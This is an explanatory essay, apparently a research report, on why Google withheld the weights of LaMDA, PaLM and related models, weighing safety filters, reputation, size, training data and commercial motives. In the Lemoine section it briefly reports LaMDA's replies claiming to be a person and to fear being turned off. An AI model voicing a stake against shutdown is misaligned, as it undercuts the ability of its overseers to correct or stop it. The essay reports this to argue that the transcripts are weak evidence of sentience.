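Google does not seem to have given a reason for withholding LaMDA's weights. One possible reason, inferred from how the safety method worked, is that the protection depended on whoever ran the model. The system dropped unsafe candidate replies while the model was running, and Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust the thresholds to suit different applications. Someone who had downloaded the weights could have set the safety threshold to zero, skipped the rating step and used the first reply, or even picked the reply with the worst safety score.

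It is hard to say how much protection this would have removed, because the results do not separate the effect of the filter from that of the training. Together, they raised the share of safe replies from 88% to 94.6%. A downloader could drop the filter, but the training on cleaned-up conversations would have stayed in the weights. Without the filter, LaMDA would probably have scored between the two figures, with roughly 5% to 12% of its replies to provocative messages being unsafe.

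That loss is real but not alarming. The same network generated and rated LaMDA's replies, so releasing the model would also have released the means of filtering them, and anyone who wanted a safe chatbot could have kept using it. Facebook had accepted much the same risk in 2020, when it released BlenderBot with a safety filter that users could remove. Google could also have started by releasing the smallest version of LaMDA, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. That version was nearly as safe as the largest in the test and smaller than the BlenderBot that ran on a single GPU.

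The argument for withholding the weights is stronger when applied to deliberate misuse. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that someone could try to damage a person's reputation or spread false information by using this technology to imitate that person's way of talking. Google could block such a user from its servers, but it could not have taken back weights it had released.

The public couldn't try LaMDA until August 2022. The unsafe replies that got past its filter explain this delay better than the fear that someone would remove the filter, because Google would have controlled the filter on its own demo. At a failure rate of 4.8%, a million provocative messages would have produced about 48,000 unsafe replies, and users could have taken a screenshot of any of them.

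### AI Test Kitchen

Google announced LaMDA 2 at its developer conference in May 2022, along with AI Test Kitchen, a phone app for trying it. Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model* describes a demonstration in which someone asked the app to imagine being at the deepest part of the ocean, and it wrote a short paragraph about a submarine in the Mariana Trench. Thousands of Google employees had already tested the app. Quartz reported that Google would next invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers to try it, and that Pichai still expected it to produce some offensive text.

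Google opened the app more widely in August. Anyone could register, and Google began admitting small groups of Android users in the United States, with iPhone users to follow, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. Google extended the app to Australia on 20 October, again gradually and by registration.

Users had three options. "Imagine It" let them name a place and explore it in words. "List It" broke a goal or topic into smaller tasks. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" was a conversation that LaMDA was supposed to bring back to dogs if the user changed the subject. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google used the ratings to improve its products.

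Chung (2022), who headed Google's research in Australia, explained in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen* why the demos were narrow. Google had asked product experts to attack the model, and they had found further harmful replies, including stereotypes about gender and culture. LaMDA also sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it could not tell them from hostile ones. Google had therefore added techniques for keeping the conversation on topic and filters for forbidden words and phrases. Chung wrote that these measures had reduced the risk but "not eliminated it".

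Because AI Test Kitchen was a hosted demo, Google could limit the number of users, restrict the subject to dogs and block words, which it could not have done if people had downloaded the model. These limits are consistent with a concern for safety, but Google might have set much the same ones if it only wanted to avoid embarrassment.

The precautions also made it hard for outsiders to judge LaMDA. Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI models, objected that Google decided which prompts people could use and how they could interact with the model, which would give them "a skewed understanding of how the system works". Google could have met part of this objection by letting people type their own prompts. Access to the weights would have met more of it, because auditors could then have compared the model's behaviour with and without the filters.

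### Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient

Between the app's announcement and its opening, LaMDA became famous because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had concluded from his conversations with it that it was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings and experiences of its own. He gave Google transcripts of nine conversations as evidence. In one, LaMDA's replies included claims that it was a person and was afraid of being turned off.

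Google placed Lemoine on leave in early June 2022. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive*, a news item on the case, the reason was a breach of confidentiality, since he had engaged a lawyer to argue that LaMDA had a right to exist and had also talked to a politician on the US House Judiciary Committee. Google said it had told him that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. The company later fired him.

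The transcripts are weak evidence of sentience, because LaMDA readily took on roles. Thoppilan and colleagues had got it to speak as Mount Everest with a single opening line. They had also warned, five months before Lemoine's suspension, that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and the warning applied even to one of Google's own engineers. Executives considering a public launch were presumably worried that the model could have this effect on someone who knew how it worked.

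Lemoine says Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022 but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. The Fox Business article gives no other source for this. Google has said that his concerns lacked merit and that he violated its employment and data-security policies, but the article doesn't include a response to his account of the release.

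The timing is plausible, since an internal controversy could easily have started before Lemoine went on leave. But he was in open conflict with Google by the time he told this story, and the story makes him important to the company's decisions. Google did announce AI Test Kitchen at that conference, so if it cancelled anything, it was probably a wider or earlier release of a demo. Lemoine does not appear to have claimed that Google was about to publish the weights.

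### The staff meeting of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it became very popular within days. At an all-staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. CNBC obtained an account of the answers, and other outlets repeated it.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a startup if it gave people wrong information. It was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and the tendency of such models to make things up. Pichai gave the same general answer and told staff that Google had a lot planned. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward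 With AI Chatbots* describes the worry as one about Google's other products, since people might also stop trusting its search results if LaMDA produced hateful misinformation.

These remarks are unusually direct evidence because the two executives were explaining a decision to their own employees. They had some reason to make the delay sound deliberate, since the staff were worried that Google had fallen behind. But they could have done that by talking only about protecting the public, and they talked about the company's reputation instead. James Manyika, a senior vice president, had put it differently to an outside audience that month, speaking of the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" that came with the technology (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

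Concerns about safety and reputation overlap. A false answer about a medicine could hurt the person who believes it and also embarrass Google. The two concerns differ most where harm can happen without anyone blaming the company, and Dean and Pichai did not discuss such cases in their reported remarks.

The executives were also talking only about products, and neither man is reported to have mentioned publishing weights. Dean said Google wanted to put language models into products where people could see them, instead of keeping them "under the covers" as before. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* describes one hidden use, in which technology from the LaMDA project helped the search engine recognise when someone might need personal help and direct them to an organisation that could offer it. A checkpoint that researchers ran on their own machines would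 have been much less likely than a Google chatbot to damage trust in Google Search.

### Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, about two months after the meeting and one day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* described Bard as an experimental chatbot that ran on LaMDA and drew on information from the web. At first only "trusted testers" could use it. On 21 March Google began admitting members of the public in the United States and the United Kingdom who signed up online.

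Bard still had faults that had worried executives in December. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post that opened it to the public, Hsiao and Collins (2023) acknowledged that it could reproduce stereotypes and confidently state falsehoods. They included a conversation in which it got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Google limited the number of exchanges in each conversation to keep Bard helpful and on topic.

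Google's standard for a public chatbot had apparently changed. The company told the newspaper behind the Fox Business article that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because of all the excitement it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. It also said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, which may have contributed. ChatGPT had probably made mistakes less damaging too, by getting people used to chatbots that make them. But the arrival of a competitor is the more obvious explanation for the speed, since two months is a short time to fix a safety problem.

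Google still kept LaMDA's weights private after Bard's release. From March 2023, any member of the public with a Bard account could try to make the chatbot say something foolish and publish the result, so preventing that kind of embarrassment was now a weaker reason to withhold the weights. Fear of deliberate misuse and the model's commercial value better explain why Google continued to withhold them.

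Google built Bard on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power and so let the company serve more people. Cost clearly affected the choice of model for a free service that Google had to run itself, but it is a weak reason to withhold weights, since people who download a model pay for their own machines. Google did not give the lightweight version's size in either announcement, though it had published the sizes of all three models in the LaMDA paper a year earlier.

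In the February announcement, Google also said that from the following month it would let individual developers, creators and companies try a "Generative Language API", which would run on LaMDA at first and on other models later. In March it announced an API under a different name, the PaLM API, and offered it to selected developers in a private preview (Google, *PaLM API & MakerSuite*, 2023). It is unclear whether any developer ever used LaMDA through it. Either way, Google was offering developers API access, not the weights.

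## PaLM: a 540-billion-parameter model described in 2022 and offered by API in 2023

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) was a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, almost four times as many as the largest LaMDA. Google published a paper about it in April 2022, gave outsiders no way to use it for the next 11 months, and then offered an API to selected developers. It never released the weights. Google had not built PaLM to chat with the public, so the fear of another Tay applies less directly than it does to Meena and LaMDA. But PaLM was so much larger than those models that Google may have thought releasing it would do little good.

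### What Google disclosed in April 2022

Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced the model on 4 April in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. Google had trained it on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, the fourth generation of the AI chips it designs for itself. This was the largest group of such chips anyone had used for training, and software called Pathways coordinated them. Of the training text, 22% was in languages other than English. Slator's *Google Pathways Language Model*, an article from a translation industry news site, gives a total of 780 billion tokens. Half came from social media conversations, 27% from web pages, 13% from books, 5% from code, 4% from Wikipedia and 1% from news.

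PaLM did better than earlier large models on 28 of 29 widely used English tasks, including answering questions and completing sentences. The researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt and did not train the model for each task. Given eight examples with the reasoning written out step by step, PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that had been trained further on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator and a program for checking answers. Children aged 9 to 12, for whom the questions were written, solve 60% on average.

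Because these scores came from prompting alone, outsiders could have checked them without the weights, using a demo or an API, but Google offered neither in April 2022.

Google was more open with information about PaLM than with its weights. The paper came with a model card, which describes a model, its intended uses and its test results, and a datasheet, which does the same for the training data. It also reported tests for bias and other risks. Google's researchers later published a good deal about running PaLM efficiently. Withholding the weights was therefore not part of a general policy of secrecy, at least in 2022.

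New staff alone do not explain the change in Google's practice, either. Narang and Chowdhery's list of contributors to PaLM includes Jacob Devlin, who had announced BERT, and Adam Roberts, who had announced T5.

### No stated reason for withholding the weights

The announcement doesn't discuss outside access to the model, let alone explain why there was none.

Narang and Chowdhery write that anyone who wants to use such a model for a particular purpose needs to analyse the harms specific to that purpose, and that researchers are still developing guardrails against malicious use. They don't argue from this that the weights should be kept private, though such an argument could start there, and it isn't clear that they had the weights in mind.

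Later statements do not explain why Google withheld the weights. Dean's account of PaLM in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (2023) describes what the model could do and what Google had built from it, but does not mention releasing it. William Fedus, a member of the PaLM team, wrote on Twitter that "540B parameters is too large for this compute budget", according to InfoQ's *Google Trains 540 Billion Parameter AI Language Model PaLM* (2022). He was criticizing how PaLM was designed and trained, not discussing who should have access to it. With the same amount of computing, Google could probably have got a better model by making it smaller and training it on more text, as DeepMind had just done with its model Chinchilla.

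Google does not seem to have explained the decision publicly anywhere else, so the possible reasons have to stand or fall on indirect evidence.

### Whether PaLM was too large to be worth releasing

Size could explain the decision without any appeal to safety or profit. If hardly anyone can run a model, publishing it helps hardly anyone.

Developers commonly use two bytes to store each weight when they run a large model. At that size, PaLM's 540 billion weights take up 1,080 gigabytes. NVIDIA's A100, one of the best AI chips on the market in 2022, came with up to 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 14 A100s just to hold the weights. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

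| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80 GB accelerators needed | Weights open to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | 1 | No |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | No |
| T5, largest | 11 billion | 22 GB | 1 | Yes |
| PaLM, middle | 62 billion | 124 GB | 2 | No |
| LaMDA, largest | 137 billion | 274 GB | 4 | No |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 352 GB | 5 | Yes |
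| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 1,080 GB | 14 | No |
| Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 40 | Yes |

(T5's download file is about twice the size given here because it uses four bytes per weight.)

These figures are minimums, since a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google ran PaLM on 64 TPU v4 chips with 32 gigabytes each, about twice the memory the weights need. The paper compares PaLM with published tests of a 530-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA and Microsoft, which ran on 16 to 32 A100s. Few university departments had that much hardware to spare in 2022, but large companies, cloud providers and national computing centres did, and some could have hosted PaLM for everyone else.

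PaLM could also run on less hardware. Pope and colleagues stored each weight in one byte instead of two and saw no noticeable loss of quality. That halves the memory needed for the weights to 540 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Such a server would have run the model slowly and could not have handled much text at once, but a research group could have used it for experiments.

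Size did not stop other developers from releasing weights. BLOOM is about a third as big as the largest PaLM, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released later, is three-quarters as big. Google itself let people download Switch-C, which has about three times as many parameters as PaLM. Switch-C uses only a small part of its network for each token, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests, but anyone who runs it still has to store all of it. Tech Brew's *Google debuts a 540 billion parameter language model that outperforms GPT-3* (2022) noted that PaLM was not Google's largest language model.

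The smaller versions of PaLM are a bigger problem for this explanation. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a paper about Google's medical version of PaLM, confirms that Google trained PaLM in three sizes, with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Google released neither of the two smaller models, although the 8-billion-parameter model would have fitted on one GPU and the 62-billion-parameter model on two. The smallest was also smaller than the largest T5, which Google had published two years earlier.

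The smaller versions would have been useful to researchers even without the largest one. Google trained all three on the same text, so comparing them shows how a model's abilities change with size, a main theme of its announcement. The smaller versions would also have allowed a staged release.

People with access to PaLM's weights could build specialised models from them. Google's researchers made Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical documents and scientific papers. According to Dean, Minerva solved 50.3% of the problems in a hard mathematics test on which the best published result had been 6.9%. Med-PaLM, the medical version, was trained much more lightly. Fine-tuning all 540 billion weights would have been extremely expensive, so the researchers left them unchanged and trained only a short string of numbers placed in front of each prompt. For this they used 65 example questions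 and answers, which a panel of five clinicians had helped to prepare. This method still requires running the full model, but it suggests that a small outside team with borrowed hardware and good data could have made something valuable from PaLM. Only Google's own researchers and their partners had the chance, and *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* had to leave Med-PaLM out of its tests because the model was not public.

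The largest PaLM's size probably made it less worth releasing, but size doesn't explain why Google also withheld a version small enough to run on a single GPU. Whatever Google's reason was, it seems to have applied to all the PaLM models.

One possible reason for withholding all three versions of PaLM is the training data. Language models can repeat memorised passages word for word, and half of PaLM's text came from social media conversations, so publishing the weights of any version might have exposed things that people had written online. Biderman (2022) notes in *Thoughts on Google's PaLM, a 540B parameter language model* that the PaLM team measured memorisation. However, there is no evidence that this risk led Google to withhold the weights, and an API can also leak memorised passages, although its owner can try to filter them out. Concern about deliberate misuse and the models' commercial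 value could also explain why Google withheld all three sizes.

### Outside code for PaLM's architecture

Google's paper described PaLM's architecture (the arrangement of its network's parts) in enough detail for programmers elsewhere to write their own versions. Some reports did not clearly distinguish such code from the model. In *Google PaLM giant language AI can explain jokes*, The Decoder wrote that "the PaLM code is available on Github", which a newcomer could easily have taken to mean that PaLM itself was available.

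PaLM's architecture was its least exclusive part. It was a variant of the Transformer, which Google had published in 2017, and at least one of its changes came from outside the company. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer first computes how the words in a text relate to one another and then processes the result. PaLM does both at the same time. Pope and colleagues found that doing them one after the other made PaLM 14% slower at generating text. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki had already used the parallel arrangement at EleutherAI, the research collective, and Biderman, who also worked there, was pleased to see Google adopt it. EleutherAI could not examine PaLM, although Google had benefited from the collective's open work.

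Code for an architecture specifies a model's calculations, but the model produces gibberish until someone trains it. To reproduce PaLM, an outsider would have needed to train it on 780 billion tokens of similar text. Google had published C4, the text used to train T5, but it did not publish PaLM's training data.

The outsider would also have needed an enormous amount of computing. Pope and colleagues give the rule that a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token. Training takes roughly three times as much, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight. The total for PaLM is therefore about:

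6 × 540 billion parameters × 780 billion tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

A TPU v4 chip can do at most 275 trillion operations per second, and InfoQ reports that PaLM's training used 46.2% of the chips' capacity. At that rate, training PaLM on 6,144 chips would take about 37 days if nothing went wrong. On the 64 chips Google used to run the finished model, training would take almost ten years. An institution could therefore have had enough hardware to use PaLM but far too little to reproduce it.

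Even a successful imitation of PaLM would have learned from different text, as the imitation of Meena had, so researchers could not have used it to verify Google's scores or to find where PaLM had picked up a particular bias. Biderman wrote that one detail of the paper would be "a god-send" if people had access to the checkpoints, and predicted that it would lead to interesting papers from Google on training dynamics, or how a model changes as it learns.

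### The PaLM API

Google first let outside developers use PaLM on 14 March 2023, a week before it opened Bard to the public. Huffman and Woodward (2023) announced the private preview in *PaLM API & MakerSuite* and promised a waiting list. MakerSuite was a companion website for writing and testing prompts. Kurian (2023) wrote in *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace* that Google also began letting "trusted testers" use its language models that day through Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses.

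The API started with a model smaller than the 540-billion-parameter version. Huffman and Woodward describe it as "efficient" without giving its size, and say that others would come soon. Tech Monitor expected the largest version to follow eventually. Google had a good economic reason to start smaller. Pope and colleagues found that when PaLM handled many requests at once, the cost per token rose in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest version cost almost nine times as much to run as the middle one. As with the lightweight LaMDA behind Bard, this explains which model Google hosted but does little to explain why it kept the weights.

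On 11 May, James and Tokumine (2023) announced in *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* that the API now ran on PaLM 2 and that any developer in the United States could sign up. Outsiders had therefore had invitation-only access to the original PaLM for about eight weeks, and Google does not appear to have offered them the largest version in that time. The early users that James and Tokumine name were all businesses, including the hamburger chain Wendy's, which used the API to help customers order by voice.

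Developers could send the model prompts for tasks such as chatting, summarising and sorting text. Google also promised tools for limited fine-tuning, generating artificial training examples and adjusting the safety filters. It planned to offer embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage so that a program can find similar ones. When Google switched the API to PaLM 2, developers could no longer use it to repeat experiments on the first model.

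Google did not publish a price at the launch, as 9to5Google's *Google's PaLM API and MakerSuite will make working with generative AI more approachable* noted, and the public preview in May was free. But Google intended to earn money from the technology eventually. Huffman and Woodward directed developers who needed a larger or more reliable service to Vertex AI, where Google later charged for PaLM 2 by the character. Google Cloud's *Legacy pricing* lists $0.00025 per thousand input characters and $0.0005 per thousand output characters. If Google had published the weights under a licence that allowed it, other cloud companies could have sold the same service.

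The rules for users are the most direct evidence about the weights. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), dated the day of the launch, forbade using the services it covered to develop machine learning models, though it does not name the PaLM API. The API's own terms from 10 May, Google's *PaLM API and MakerSuite Additional Terms of Service* (2023), prohibited attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models and gave "parameter weights" as an example. Users also could not build models that competed with the API, bypass its safety features, or use it for anything beyond testing and prototypes. Google could use whatever they submitted to improve its products.

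These terms show that by May 2023 Google was actively guarding the weights, whereas in 2020 it had said it might release Meena's. The ban on building competitors suggests a commercial motive, and the ban on bypassing the filters suggests concern about safety or reputation. But companies routinely put such clauses in their contracts, so they are weak evidence of what Google's leaders feared most. In the August 2023 version of the terms, Google allowed developers to use the API in finished products but kept the ban on extracting weights.

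Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2023), which applied to the preview on Vertex AI from May, barred customers from disclosing the model's output to a third party without Google's written permission. Taken literally, this rule would have stopped researchers from quoting the model's answers in a paper.

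## The models Google kept releasing

While Google withheld the weights of Meena, LaMDA and PaLM, it kept releasing those of other language models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which let even its competitors build products on them. Google therefore had no general rule against open weights in these years. Comparing the released and withheld models gives more direct evidence about its decisions on weights than the reporting on its internal debates does.

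### What Google released and what it withheld

Google released its next open model in the same year it announced Meena. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of T5 trained on web text in 101 languages. Google released the model in five sizes, the largest with five times as many parameters as Meena. The table compares the later open models with those Google withheld.

| Model | Date | Largest version (parameters) | Trained on or adapted from | Weights |
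|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | November 2020 | 13 billion | mC4, a multilingual collection of web text | Apache 2.0 |
| FLAN | September 2021 | 137 billion | LaMDA | Withheld |
| ExT5 | November 2021 | 11 billion | T5 | Withheld |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | Specially curated text | Withheld |
| UL2 | Second quarter of 2022 | 20 billion | C4 | Apache 2.0 |
| Minerva | 2022 | 540 billion | PaLM | Withheld |
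| Flan-T5 | October 2022 | 11 billion | T5 | Apache 2.0 |
| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | 540 billion | PaLM | Withheld |
| Switch-C | By November 2022 | 1.6 trillion | C4 | Apache 2.0 |
| Flan-UL2 | Early 2023 | 20 billion | UL2 | Apache 2.0 |

Several of these entries rely on a timeline in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) that marks each model as public or not public. GLaM and Minerva are not on it, but Google does not appear to have released either. The date for Switch-C is when Hugging Face put up a page for it, and Google may have posted its own copy earlier. The table leaves out some relatives of T5, including ByT5, which reads text as bytes instead of tokens, and LongT5, which handles long documents. The documentation for T5X, Google's software for training such models, lists checkpoints for both.

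Google made fewer separate decisions to withhold weights than the table suggests. FLAN is LaMDA with some further training, and Minerva and Flan-PaLM are PaLM with some further training. Publishing any of these three would have given outsiders most of what Google was withholding in the original model, so the decisions to withhold LaMDA and PaLM more or less covered them too.

### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

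Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM make the cleanest comparison because they come from one paper, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). Google gave T5 and PaLM the same extra training but released only Flan-T5.

This training, called instruction tuning, makes a model better at doing what a user asks. Without it, a model sometimes repeats a request instead of carrying it out, as Wei and Tay (2022) note in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*. The researchers took more than 1,800 language tasks, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and phrased them as instructions with correct answers. Some training examples included solved cases in the prompt, and some spelled out the reasoning behind the answer. The researchers then tested the models on tasks they had left out of the training.

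One of these tests, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores about 25%. Another, BIG-Bench Hard, has 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, give these scores:

| Model | Parameters | Weights | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Hard, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | Open | 55.1% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
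| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | Open | 55.7% | 45.9% | 42.7% |
| Flan-PaLM | 62 billion | Withheld | 59.6% | 47.5% | 44.9% |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | Withheld | 73.5% | 57.9% | 66.3% |

The Flan-T5 models that Google released were quite capable. Before instruction tuning, the largest T5 scored 25.9% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Longpre and colleagues report that even the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4% when the prompt included solved examples, compared with 47.1% for an instruction-tuned version of Meta's 175-billion-parameter model.

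But the largest Flan-PaLM was far better than anything Google released. It beat Flan-T5 by 18 points on MMLU and by 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard when the models wrote out their reasoning.

Google's decision to withhold the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM is harder to explain, because the model was only slightly ahead of the open models. Tay and colleagues say that Flan-UL2 comes close to it, averaging 49.1% on four tests against Flan-PaLM's 49.9%. There seems to be an error, because the four scores they list for Flan-PaLM average 52.2%. But even a three-point gap is small compared with the 15 points between the two sizes of Flan-PaLM.

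Google also published the instruction data and the code for preparing it. Longpre and colleagues object that research increasingly depends on data that outsiders can't get, as with GPT-3, and that this "inhibits the research community's ability" to analyse and improve the methods. They don't extend the complaint to PaLM's weights, though it applies equally to them. An outsider who wanted to make Flan-PaLM then lacked only PaLM itself and the hardware. According to Wei and Tay, the extra training took 0.2% of the computing used to train PaLM originally.

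### Size

Google released Switch-C, the largest model in the table, so the number of parameters doesn't separate the released models from the withheld ones.

Size doesn't explain which models Google withheld. Google released Switch-C but withheld GLaM, which has fewer parameters. The two are comparable because both use only some of their parameters for each input, as *Switch Transformers* explains for Switch-C (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2022). Among smaller models, Google withheld Meena at 2.6 billion parameters and the smallest PaLM at 8 billion, but released mT5 at 13 billion and UL2 at 20 billion.

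Switch-C was of little use to most people, though. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Switch Transformers C* gives its size as 3.1 terabytes and warns that it isn't "ready-to-use", because it has only learned to fill in missing words and needs fine-tuning before it can do anything else. Google was releasing a model for researchers to study, but few of them could handle one that large.

### Capability

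Capability better explains which models Google withheld, at least for the strongest ones. Dean reports that Minerva scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. UL2 scored 10.2%, even with a calculator and several attempts at each question combined. Google released nothing in these years that came near its best models at this kind of reasoning.

Capability does not readily explain why Google withheld its weaker models. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, UL2, which Google released, scored 63.0% and the smallest PaLM 63.9%, both without seeing any solved examples. In a summarisation test that measures how many two-word sequences a model's summary shares with a reference summary, UL2 scored 8.6, the smallest PaLM 7.9, and the largest LaMDA 5.4. So Google withheld models that did little or no better on these tests than one it released. It may have made a single decision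 for all three PaLM models, based on the largest. In that case capability could still be the reason, but Google was not judging each model on its own capability.

The comparison with UL2 also makes it hard to believe that Google withheld the smallest PaLM mainly for fear of misuse. UL2 has about 13 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI held back in 2019 for that reason. In the release announcement, *UL2 20B*, Tay and Dehghani (2022) say they hope it will lead to faster progress in language models, and they don't mention misuse. A spammer who had UL2 would have gained little from the smallest PaLM, though this argument doesn't apply to the largest PaLM.

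### Training data

Training text distinguishes the models Google released from those it withheld better than size or capability does. Google trained the released models on C4 or mC4, both made from public web pages, and trained Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 further on instruction data that it also published. Half of the training text for LaMDA and PaLM, which Google withheld, was online conversation. Tay and colleagues describe the data for GLaM and PaLM as "specially curated".

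The difference in training data could have mattered to Google partly because of privacy. PaLM could repeat conversations it had memorised, while T5 and UL2 could reveal only text that Google had already published in C4.

The other reason is that good data is commercially valuable. Tay and colleagues write that C4 is known to be less effective for training than the curated collections. A competitor that downloaded PaLM would have got much of the benefit of Google's data without collecting or cleaning it. Either privacy or profit could therefore explain the pattern.

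One exception is ExT5, a version of T5 that Longpre and colleagues list as not public. Facebook had released BlenderBot after training it on Reddit comments, so conversational data doesn't rule out a release, though Google's lawyers may have been more cautious than Facebook's.

### Closeness to a product

Google may instead have withheld the models it expected to turn into products. It had tried LaMDA in Google Assistant from 2020 and later used it for Bard, and it sold access to PaLM's successor. The open models were less suited to such uses. Tay and Dehghani write that models like T5 do well after fine-tuning but do poorly when a user only gives them a few examples in a prompt. For open-ended writing, they recommend the type of model that includes PaLM and LaMDA.

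Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 blur this distinction because they follow instructions without further training. In *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, the post that released Flan-UL2, Tay (2023) calls the Flan models relatively cheap to launch and serve, and notes that they are free and have an unrestrictive licence. A startup could have built a business on them. Tay also warns that they were trained mainly on academic tasks with short answers, so they would have made rather terse chatbots. Google was evidently willing to give away some commercially useful models, but not its most useful ones.

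GLaM and Minerva don't fit this explanation very well. Minerva solved maths and science problems, and neither model seems to have become a product under its own name. Minerva might still fit because releasing it would have exposed PaLM. GLaM fits only if Google was protecting what the model might become, and that assumption could explain withholding almost any model.

A model's training data and its closeness to a product are also hard to separate. Google trained LaMDA on conversations because it wanted a model that could converse, and that data made LaMDA both useful as a chatbot and awkward to release.

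### How Google approved the release of UL2

In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, UL2 co-lead Yi Tay describes how the model got permission for release. He says he began working on it over the December holidays in 2021, using computing power he already had. UL2 was released as a kind of "big brother of T5". It had a new training method, but it used the same C4 text and, at 20 billion parameters, was not much larger than T5. He says releasing it this way was "the easiest because there was precedence".

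This is one researcher's recollection of one decision, given two years later. He doesn't say who gave the approval or what would have made them refuse. But he is talking about weights, not demos. He had also left Google for a competitor by then, so he had no obvious reason to make its procedures look good.

His account suggests a less dramatic explanation for the pattern in the table. Google had already accepted the risks of publishing T5 and C4, so UL2's reviewers had little new to consider. A request to release LaMDA or PaLM would have raised new questions about data, products and the company's reputation, and someone would have had to argue for the release. If so, the training data mattered partly because it made a model look familiar to reviewers.

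Releasing a model took some effort even when there was a precedent. The UL2 paper credits Mostafa Dehghani, the other co-leader, with helping with the "open sourcing process and procedures". The effort involved might explain why ExT5's weights were not released. Its researchers may never have asked to release them, though there is no direct evidence of that.

Tay also distinguishes between projects that researchers started themselves, such as UL2, and large efforts directed partly from above, such as PaLM. The UL2 team could ask to publish a model to which the company had not committed hundreds of people or thousands of chips. PaLM's researchers were probably in a weaker position to ask, whatever they thought about open weights.

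Precedent can't explain how the difference began, because Google was already treating Meena and T5 differently in early 2020, before it released UL2 or withheld PaLM.

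## Evidence that Google was protecting its business

Google may have had two commercial reasons to hold back its language models. A chatbot could draw people away from Google Search, which earned most of the company's money, and competitors could copy whatever Google published. Court testimony, news reports and Google executives provide some evidence for both. Nearly all of it concerns products and research papers, so it is only indirect evidence about weights.

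### How a chatbot could hurt Google Search

Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, and Fox Business reported that most of it came from search advertising. Advertisers generally pay when someone clicks on their ad. A person looking for a vacuum cleaner might open several search results and click on an ad or two. If a chatbot recommends one, that person has less reason to click on anything. Google could put ads in the chatbot's answers, but a paragraph has less room for them than a page of results.

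This gives Google a reason to hold back that a startup doesn't have. Suppose Google earns three cents when someone types a question into its search engine, and any company earns one cent when someone asks its chatbot instead (both numbers are invented). Google loses two cents on every question that moves from its search engine to its chatbot, whereas a startup with no search engine gains one cent. But once a startup has a popular chatbot, many of those questions will leave Google Search anyway, and Google is better off earning one cent than nothing. A company that reasoned this way would keep its chatbot private until a competitor released one, and then rush to release its own.

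Chatbot answers also cost money to produce. The largest LaMDA model needs about 55 trillion arithmetic operations for a 200-token answer, and LaMDA generated several candidates for each message. But the cost seems too small to explain much. Google later charged $0.0005 per thousand characters of PaLM 2's output. At that price, a billion thousand-character answers a day would cost about $180 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue. Google may have been selling at a loss, and answers were probably more expensive to produce in 2021, but even at ten times the price, the total would have been under 1% of revenue.

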